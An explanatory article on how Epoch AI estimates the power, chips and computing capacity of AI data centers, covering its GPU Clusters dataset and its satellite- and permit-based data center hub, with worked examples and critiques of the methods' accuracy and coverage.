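# How Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers: the GPU clusters dataset and the Frontier Data Centers hub

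## The terms, and the first dataset: GPU clusters counted from public reports

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses chips specialized for AI. Most of these chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), but some are in-house designs such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI, treats buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. Companies train and run their AI models at these sites, so the size of the sites matters to people judging what a company or country can build and to people planning electricity grids.

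Owners seldom publish full figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes this secrecy partly to competition, since a company gains attention by announcing a large system but may prefer to hide from rivals how many it has. The Top500, a long-running public ranking of supercomputers, depends on voluntary submissions, and its benchmark uses high-precision arithmetic that AI work doesn't need. Commercial analysts sell access to their own databases and usually don't disclose their methods.

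Many of the estimates use electrical power as an intermediate step, but "power" can refer to three different quantities, and a reported figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is. Suppose the AI chips at a site draw 100 MW at full load. Epoch AI estimates from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems that the servers holding those chips draw 153 MW (server power), because they also contain ordinary processors and networking parts. Switches, management machines and other equipment outside the AI servers raise the total to about 174 MW (IT power). Cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it to about 244 MW for the whole site (total facility power).

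Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power, usually calculated from averages over a period of operation. Epoch's newer work uses peak PUE, the ratio of the two capacities at full load, which is 1.4 in the example above. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak computing rate.

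### Two datasets and several names

Epoch AI has published two open datasets of these sites. It released the first in April 2025 as AI Supercomputers, together with the paper by Pilz and colleagues, and later renamed it GPU Clusters. A GPU cluster is a large set of AI chips on one campus. The old name was inaccurate for many clusters because, as Epoch notes, they do work unrelated to AI or lack the fast networking that the most demanding AI jobs require.

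Epoch was already using the new name on November 4, 2025, when it launched its second dataset, the Frontier Data Centers hub. The hub draws on satellite images and permits as well as company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it covered 13 large US sites at launch, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide.

By late April 2026, the clusters dataset's web page carried a notice that the dataset "is deprecated", with a pointer to the hub. Epoch AI did not date the notice or give a reason for it. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI can independently check a site's capacity and progress for the hub, while the clusters dataset depends on what owners and journalists choose to report. Epoch AI later renamed the hub AI Data Centers and updated the pointer to match. The documentation under the new title, *AI data centers*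 (2026), has a citation date of June 2026.

The older dataset is still worth examining because some of the hub's first leads came from it (OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already listed), and because the hub still uses a later version of its power formula.

### How Epoch built the clusters dataset

Pilz and colleagues started with automated web searches. A script queried Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. They also searched country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. The team gave the text of each page to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and told it to list any cluster in the article, with the number and type of its chips in brackets. After removing duplicates, they had roughly 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand.

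The team found more clusters by going through the Top500, the results of MLPerf (an AI hardware benchmark), Epoch's own database of notable AI models and a marketplace for renting GPUs. The Top500 reports accelerator cores rather than chips, so the team divided the number of cores by the known number per chip, after testing this method on systems whose chip counts they already knew. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. For each candidate, the team then looked for the number and type of chips, the opening date, the owner, the location and any reported performance. An Epoch staff member rechecked more than 500 of the entries, concentrating on outliers, most Chinese systems and those that were unusually large for their time.

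To qualify for the dataset, a system must have its AI chips on one continuous campus. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), when it first becomes operational, it must also have at least 1% of the theoretical performance of the largest known cluster at that time. Theoretical performance is the number of chips times the peak rate on the data sheet, in whichever of the 32-, 16- or 8-bit number formats is fastest. A moving threshold makes sense because the leading system of 2019 would look small five years later. For clusters that opened after 2024, Epoch fixed the threshold at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which was 1% of the leading cluster's performance at the end of 2024. The dataset can also include planned clusters that seem likely to qualify once built, though the paper's analysis leaves them out.

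Each record describes a cluster at one point in time. If an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips, the upgraded cluster gets its own record, linked to the old one. With a single record, a site that grew in stages would appear too large at the start or too small at the end. The opening date is the day at least 80% of the cluster could run a workload. Owners rarely announce that day, so Epoch AI uses the first date it can confirm the cluster was running, which is often a few months later.

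A certainty field records how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. Epoch AI lowers this rating when researchers had to fill gaps. For example, they might know a site's power capacity but not its chips, and estimate its performance from the efficiency of the chips it most likely used. The standard analysis includes only "Confirmed" and "Likely" entries.

In the public version, Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese entries and rounds their numbers to one significant figure to protect its sources. Chinese owners had reportedly become less open after American think tanks wrote about their systems, and Epoch did not want to prompt more deletions. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since lost the information or now served malware. Only 286 of the 482 records in the public table link to a source, probably in large part because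 Epoch strips the links from Chinese entries, and outsiders cannot check the rest.

### Power and cost from a chip count

Only about 15% of the systems came with a power figure from the owner. For the others Epoch AI used a formula:

Power = chip power × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

Chip power is the thermal design power on the data sheet, roughly the most a chip draws under sustained load. The factor of 1.82 accounts for the rest of the computing equipment (CPUs, switches, storage) and comes from the specifications of Nvidia's DGX H100 server. For PUE, Epoch took the averages for all US data centers from a 2024 government-commissioned report and subtracted 0.29, the difference in 2023 between the overall average and the PUE of specialized AI facilities. That gives 1.14 for 2023 and 1.10 for 2025.

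Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest in the dataset in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips rated at 700 W each:

- The chips alone: 200,000 × 700 W = 140 MW
- With the other computing equipment: 140 MW × 1.82 ≈ 255 MW
- With cooling and losses: 255 MW × 1.10 ≈ 280 MW

The paper's figure is 300 MW, and rounding explains only part of the gap. Pilz and colleagues give an overhead factor of 2.03 instead of 1.82, citing the same Nvidia server. A factor of 2.03 leads to 312 MW, which they rounded down. The published records seem to be based on 1.82. For example, the table lists a calculated power of 40.07 MW for Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which is exactly what 37,632 chips at 500 W yield with a factor of 1.82 and a PUE of 1.17.

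A difference of 11% is tolerable for this kind of work, but the PUE is a bigger concern. The formula is supposed to give peak demand, yet a PUE of 1.10 reflects average operation, and cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. The hub now assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for most sites outside the largest cloud companies, and at that value the same chips would need about 357 MW.

Pilz and colleagues checked their calculated power against reported power wherever they had both and found a correlation of 0.97. This is only limited support for the estimates, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were 30% too low. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since some owners give the load of the computing equipment and others that of the whole facility.

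The cost formula is similar. It multiplies the chip price by the number of chips, then by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network between servers and 0.85 for an assumed bulk discount. It excludes the building and the electricity. The paper estimates that Colossus cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per installed chip. The method can be far off. For Frontier, Epoch AI lists a calculated cost of $967 million and a reported cost of $620 million, both in 2025 dollars. This may be one of the harder cases, because national laboratories get unusually steep discounts. Even so, Pilz and colleagues claim only that the true cost is within a factor of about three of their estimate nine times out of ten.

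### What the paper found in early 2025

The dataset behind the paper had 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones that the team needed to identify the leading systems at the start of 2019. Pilz and colleagues set aside planned systems, possible duplicates, doubtful entries and systems that might be spread over several campuses. They then fitted growth trends to the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they first became operational.

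Performance in that group grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per cluster and the performance of each chip contributed about equally, each rising 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Energy efficiency improved by about a third a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

The paper also broke down the dataset's total computing capacity by type of owner and by country. Companies owned about 40% of it in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States hosted about 75% in March 2025, and China about 15%.

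These results date from early 2025, and the largest sites have since grown faster. The paper extended the trend from Colossus and projected that the leading system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. That was clearly too low, since Epoch AI, now using the hub's data, estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 760,000 by May 28, 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though this rate is not strictly comparable with the paper's, which describes the top ten rather than only the record holder.

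### What the dataset missed

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset captured 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in the kind of clusters they were counting. Epoch AI estimates that the hub's coverage is much higher, at 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

A small sample can still be a good one if it misses things evenly. This one did not. The paper compares the chips in the dataset with press and analyst estimates of what large buyers owned at the end of 2024:

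| Company | Outside estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 chips of the H100's generation | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 200,000 H100s | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | none | 0% |

The paper's text gives 20% for Microsoft and 10% for Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, but the table gives zero for AWS. A footnote suggests why. AWS had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s, a tenth of the estimated total, but hadn't said whether the chips were on one campus, and the team left them out of the analysis.

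Coverage varies just as much by chip type. The dataset contains 20–37% of all H100s made up to the end of 2024, about 12% of the older A100s, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and its customers like to advertise their installations, while Google kept its TPUs for its own data centers and had little reason to publicize more than a few. The search also favored Nvidia chips, since three of the query phrases named them.

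Even so, the paper and the dataset's web page both describe the overall distribution as "broadly representative". That claim is wrong for companies and chip types, as the paper largely acknowledges. It leaves both breakdowns out of its analysis, and an appendix describes the data on chip types as "likely not representative of the broader field". Epoch AI later estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The clusters dataset had very little data on two of those five companies.

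The finding that ownership has shifted from public to private is much more reliable. Governments and universities tend to publish what they build, but companies often don't. The dataset therefore probably understates the private share, and correcting this bias would strengthen the finding.

Country shares fall in between. Pilz and colleagues could check only China, against yearly totals from the market research firm IDC, and found coverage of 10–20%, the same range as for the world. They find this reassuring, but the range leaves China's share uncertain. If the dataset covered 20% of Chinese capacity and 10% of everyone else's, China's true share in March 2025 was about 8%; if those percentages were reversed, it was about 26%. The United States leads in either case. Changes over time are less reliable. Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, while IDC's total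 grew only 1.7-fold, so better coverage roughly doubled the apparent growth factor.

The nine-month doubling also depends on whether the team found the largest systems. They could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a cluster in the dataset. The hub now allows a more direct test. The paper lists a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s as the world's largest in June 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's Papillion site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, and that three more Google sites had between 38,000 and 65,000 by late November. All the TPUs in the clusters dataset total roughly 25,000.

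So the 2024 top ten was missing several clusters that belonged in it. The estimated growth rate could still be right if the undercount stayed about the same from year to year, and Google was probably missing from the earlier lists too. But the narrow interval of 2.4 to 2.7 covers only the scatter among the clusters the team found and leaves out the uncertainty about those it missed.

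## Finding a site and estimating its power from satellite images and permits

A count based on public reports misses companies that don't disclose their chips, as it did with Google. A large data center is harder to hide than a purchase of chips because it takes up a lot of land and has cooling equipment outdoors. For the hub, Epoch AI looks for the buildings and uses the equipment around them to estimate how much power they can draw.

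### From a news report to a set of buildings

Public reports provide many of the first leads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other organizations' databases and the clusters dataset as starting points. The New York Times alerted the team to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, but for one site the team knew only that it was in Madison County. They looked through satellite images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land near buildings that could be data centers. They confirmed the match by comparing the site with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When a visual search fails, the team uses AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address.

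The team has found other sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for parts of Meta's Prometheus data center, they noticed new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that finding a very large data center from images alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to the hub. The Madison County search doesn't contradict this argument, since the team already knew the county, the owner and the building design.

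Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment, around the building or on its roof. It usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.
- Backup generators, which are rectangular units in a row along the side of the building. They have no fans on top, but their exhaust stacks may be visible.
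- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### What the images show

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images often enough to show roughly when land clearing began, when buildings went up and when they got their roofs. But each pixel covers 10 m, so a cooling tower fan 5.5 m across is smaller than one pixel. At 30 cm per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists finds that 50 cm is enough to recognize generators, substations and most other features, but that the small fans on some chillers become distinct only at resolutions finer than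 30 cm. Epoch AI recommends 30 cm or finer for identifying cooling equipment, because its power estimates depend on counting the fans.

The team buys these sharper images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, or pays for a satellite to take a new one. A recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is probably one reason the hub has only three of the Madison County site.

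Epoch AI can build a timeline of a site by combining free and commercial images. Its *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2, 2023. In March 2025, workers were still installing generators and chillers at the first five buildings. Epoch AI treats all five as operational from June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for five months and their generators had been in place since April 10. An October image confirmed that all five had their cooling equipment and generators. The entry gives them a combined IT power of 284 MW, or about 57 MW each.

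The June date is inferred from construction progress, and nothing in the image shows that the chips were running. Sometimes there is more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia, uses colored smears over the cooling tower fans as one clue. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each color. Water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside also suggest that a building is in use. In March 2026, one Horinger building had its cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May, after fan smears and parked cars had appeared.

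The team sometimes also uses drone video and thermal images, which help show whether a building is running and exactly what cooling and power equipment it has. None of these images can show how many chips are inside.

### What permits and other filings add

Images also show little about buildings planned for uncleared land, and they may not show who owns the chips. Local filings can help with both. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air. According to Epoch AI, the permit documents give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications often include blueprints, the address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. Sites that generate their own power with gas turbines need an air permit for those too.

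Other filings can be as useful. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln*, an entry on a site in Nebraska, cites an application to the Army Corps of Engineers with a seven-phase construction plan, and a rezoning approval that gives the building's height. For the Goodnight data center, the team used a tax abatement agreement with the developer, Crusoe. Such agreements typically describe what the developer promises to build in return for lower taxes.

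Owners often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak load, and then the generators' total capacity is a good guide to facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company training an AI model can resume from a saved copy after an outage, so it may not want to pay for generators to keep every chip running.

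Companies change the plans described in their permits, and their announcements can be too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in late August.

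### How the cooling model works

When the team doesn't know how many chips a site has, it often estimates power from the cooling equipment. This works because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the chips produce it.

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of cooling unit and features visible from above (the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area) to predict how much heat the unit can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine that blows outside air over its coils, the regression uses the number of fans. Cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, have a separate model.

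Two formulas turn cooling capacity into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI gives no number for it in its documentation, but explains that cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE. For example, a site with 140 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4 could have an IT power of 100 to 140 MW. The values for individual sites should be in the calculation spreadsheets, which Epoch AI links for every site.

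Epoch AI uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else. It based these values partly on an industry survey that found an average PUE of 1.44 at data centers of 30 MW or more, and on Google's reported average of 1.09 in 2025. It expects peak values to be slightly higher than these averages. Epoch AI replaces the default when it has evidence of a significantly different value. The type of cooling matters a lot because, according to Epoch AI, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

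At launch, the hub tracked total facility power. It now ranks sites by IT power, so an older figure for a site can be higher than a newer one even if the estimate hasn't changed. For the 99 sites it now covers, Epoch AI estimates 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, about 1.3 times as much.

### Google Omaha: the worked example

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. To check this, Epoch AI takes a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm) from a permit document and converts it with standard industry ratios:

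- 144,480 gpm ÷ 3 gpm per cooling tower ton = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 W per ton ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%, but they don't describe the same equipment. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft for the applicant Westwood Solutions LLC, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gpm, for a total of 144,480 gpm. Seven towers would account for half of that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

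Epoch AI's example probably attributes the cooling of two buildings to one. The model could instead be overestimating the cooling at this building by a factor of two, but that is much less likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building an IT power of 79 MW, or 158 MW for the pair. The 210.5 MW of cooling would imply an overhead of 2.7 if it served a single building, which is far too high, and 1.33 if it served both.

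The capacity of the backup generators also fits the lower figure. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists 81 main generator engines for the two buildings, with a combined fuel input of about 590 MW. Diesel generators typically convert 35–40% of fuel energy into electricity, so these would produce 205–235 MW. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each would need about 190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the generators could supply them with a modest reserve.

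So the cooling model probably fits this site well, and the mistake is in the description. However, an overhead of 1.33 is higher than the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, which shouldn't happen under Epoch AI's definition. Spare equipment could explain this. If one tower in seven is a backup, the other six can remove about 90 MW, and the ratio falls to 1.14. The permit figure is also only an approximate check on the model, because the conversion from gallons to megawatts assumes that the water cools by about 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, and a larger drop would mean more cooling from the same flow.

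Permits can also reveal expansion plans. In a later notice for the same site, *Westwood Solutions LLC* (July 2026), the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow another 24 two-cell cooling towers and 76 more main generators. Epoch AI's entry projects three buildings beyond the first two, at 79 MW each, and already counts one of the three as operational. At seven towers per building, those three would need only 21 towers, so the final capacity could be higher than projected. The expansion would also have about three main generators per tower, compared with nearly six at the first two buildings. If the new towers and generators are similar in size to the earlier ones, a power estimate based only on the new generators would be much too low.

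### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it, including factors like fan speed that aren't visible from above. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. It describes its estimates as "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

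This range is not an independent test of the model, because the team tuned the model using the reference data, along with theoretical considerations. Before the tuning, the largest error was higher. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Sites with a second source of information are probably better documented than the rest, so their equipment is easier to identify correctly.

Epoch AI's broader error figure is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 100 MW has an 80% chance of truly being between about 71 and 140 MW. Epoch AI attributes this figure to "additional analysis" that its documentation doesn't describe. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* repeats the figure and adds that estimates based on a known number of chips are more reliable than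 those based on cooling equipment.

The team also revises its figures as it learns more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatically generated changelog, records a reduction in Horinger's estimated power from 184 to 170 MW on November 6, 2026.

### Where the method breaks down

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than the regression does. When the team applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and remove less heat for their size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original result, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources of evidence. The team noticed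 this error because the result was so unrealistic, and a misidentification that produced a plausible number would be harder to catch.

The site's future power has been uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 GW by late 2027, but described the estimate as more speculative than most. By July 2026, Epoch AI was projecting 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW for the whole facility at the default peak PUE. The projection changed partly because Microsoft had replaced its original layout for much of the site with a new nine-building design. The evidence about the first two buildings also conflicts. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, while Epoch AI expects those buildings to reach only 737 MW of IT power, in February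 2027.

The estimates depend heavily on identifying the equipment, so outsiders need to know how the team reads the images. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes Epoch AI's published methodology for not explaining this in detail. The criticism is only partly true of the current documentation, which describes the three main features, marks them on sample images and recommends a resolution. Many site entries also explain why the team considers a building operational. But the documentation doesn't explain how to tell a cooling tower from an air-cooled condenser, a distinction the team missed at Fairwater. The Federation's own guide gives a useful rule for telling towers from air-cooled chillers (towers have a few large fans, while chillers have many small ones), but it doesn't cover condensers either.

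The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard AWS design, which has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's in-house AI chips. The entry for Madison County, Mississippi, lists the cooling type as "Unknown" and bases its power estimate on regulatory filings, third-party reporting and chip efficiency. This gap may affect some of the largest sites, including Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is second in the hub at 1,037 MW of IT power. New Carlisle is probably the Indiana site that the team used to recognize the Madison County buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space.

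Some local governments don't publish permits online, and the rules vary even more between countries. Without permits, the team has little information about future buildings, especially before construction starts.

### How much of the world's capacity the hub covers

At launch, the hub covered about 15% of global AI computing capacity, or roughly 2.5 million H100e. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI had expanded it to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity. By December 3, the hub had about 99 sites, but its estimated share had risen only to 46%. New sites raise the share only if they add capacity faster than the world total grows.

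Epoch AI calculates the hub's coverage by comparing the hub's total capacity with an estimate of worldwide capacity from its separate database of chip sales. The 90% interval around the result is wide, and the hub could be missing anywhere from less than a quarter to more than two-thirds of the world's capacity.

Some of the missing capacity is in small data centers, which are harder to find and get less news coverage. Epoch AI also sets a threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, with a lower one outside the United States so that American sites dominate the hub less. It mostly limits the hub to data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so coverage would stay below 100% even if the team found every qualifying site.

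## From megawatts to chips, H100-equivalents and cost

Two sites with the same IT power can differ several-fold in computing capacity, depending on which chips they hold. Epoch AI converts between the two quantities with its chip model, a short set of formulas.

### The chip model

If a company discloses the type and number of its chips, the model gives the IT power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

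Server power per chip is the server's total power divided by its number of AI chips. The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI based this factor on expert advice and on Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 AI chips. It applies the same factor to every type of chip.

Suppose a company says it has 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips in servers that draw 1.8 kW per chip. The servers would need 90 MW, so the IT power would be about 103 MW.

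Nvidia's product names can cause a twofold error in chip counts. A GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200s, so 50,000 GB200s should mean 100,000 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who give a number of GB200s usually mean individual B200s, but the team cross-checks each case.

When a company doesn't disclose its chips, the team starts from the IT power and works backward:

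Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Server overhead is the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips alone. For Nvidia chips, the team calculates it from data sheets. For all other chips, the team replaces both overheads with a combined factor of 1.74, which also comes from the GB200 NVL72.

Epoch AI lists Lake Mariner, a data center that Anthropic uses, with 210 MW of IT power and 125,600 Google TPU v7 chips, or 1.67 kW per chip. Dividing by 1.74 gives a chip power of about 960 W. But Google designs its own servers, and their overhead could easily differ from Nvidia's. If the true factor were 1.5, the same 210 MW would support 16% more chips.

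### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips can do arithmetic in several number formats. Using fewer bits per number makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate in 8-bit formats because, as far as it knows, most training runs for the leading AI models use 8-bit floating-point numbers. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate instead, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership.

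Nvidia's data sheets usually quote the rate "with sparsity". This is a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and it doubles the quoted speed. It only helps if the model has zeros in the right places, and most AI work doesn't use it, so the team halves the quoted rate. For the H100, that reduces 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The conversion is then:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

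A B200 can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without sparsity. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example can therefore do 2.5 × 10²⁰, or about 126,000 H100e. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and each TPU v7 as about 2.3.

### How Epoch guesses the chip type

When a site's chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from the chips the owner was acquiring at the time. It assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. This method gives Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026.

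The ownership figures are estimates too. For the largest buyers of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that about half of its data center revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%.

These figures describe whole companies, so a single site can differ from its owner's average. Google accounted for an estimated 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so some Google buildings probably hold Nvidia chips, even though Epoch assumes by default that Google's sites use TPUs.

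The one-quarter lag is also uncertain. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a company that assembles servers. Installation can then take weeks or months. If the real lag is longer than a quarter, the team will sometimes assume a site has newer chips than it does and overestimate its computing capacity.

Using the ownership dataset to infer the chips at a site also risks circular reasoning, because the dataset takes xAI's holdings from the hub and bases its Amazon figures partly on the hub's analysis of Amazon sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the dataset that don't come from the hub. This restriction matters little for xAI, which disclosed its chips, but it leaves less evidence for Amazon.

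### A worked case: Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) go through the full calculation for one site in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The cooling model gives four buildings a combined IT power of 286 MW. The hub lists them at 216 MW because Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding development zone. Three of the buildings were running by November 2026, with 170 MW.

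To work out which chips the buildings contain, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and a four-month lag. This gave a mix of Ascend 910C and older 910B chips in the first building and only 910Cs in the others. They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation in total. A 910C counts as roughly 0.76 H100e. The result is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

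The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, while the top of Epoch's usual error range for IT power alone is about twice the bottom. The power range is an 80% interval, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

As a check, Cottier and Bye note that their estimate implies Horinger has 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This does little more than rule out an absurdly high estimate, since 5% or 20% would also have been plausible.

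### The chip guess can matter more than the power estimate

Dividing computing capacity by IT power for several of the hub's entries shows how much depends on the chip:

| Site | Chips | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 480 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 790 |
| Meta Aiken | Nvidia B300 | 1,140 |
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 1,400 |
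| QTS Cedar Rapids, second phase (projected) | Nvidia Rubin | 2,540 |

Even without the projected site, the highest value is about three times the lowest. Knowing the owner rules out many possible mistakes, but guessing the wrong chip generation can still double the result, as the two Nvidia rows show.

Sites can therefore rank differently by power and by computing capacity. In the November 27, 2026 version of the hub, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946 MW. By computing capacity, Colossus 2 was first, with 1,112,000 H100e compared with New Carlisle's 818,000. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia chips, which deliver about 50% more peak computing per megawatt than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle.

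Epoch AI can also change its guess after publication. On November 6, 2026, it cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the IT power went only from 199 to 197 MW. The old entry listed 100,700 chips, all 910Cs. The new one lists 22,800 910Cs, 33,300 910Bs, 33,100 of Huawei's newer 950PRs and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market under US export controls, and each one counts as only about 0.15 H100e. The H20s are nearly half of the chips in the new entry but provide about a quarter of its computing capacity.

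This revision also changed the ranking of Chinese sites. In an article dated six days later, Cottier and Bye still describe Wuhu as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That fits the old figure for Wuhu, but at the revised 53,000 H100e, Wuhu is about a third smaller than Horinger.

On the same day, Epoch AI lowered Horinger's projected capacity from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e, even though its projected power rose slightly. The projection includes a future building with about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which add about 37,000 H100e, or 0.49 each. The 950DT is newer than the 910C but has a much lower H100e rating, so it would be wrong to assume that each generation is faster.

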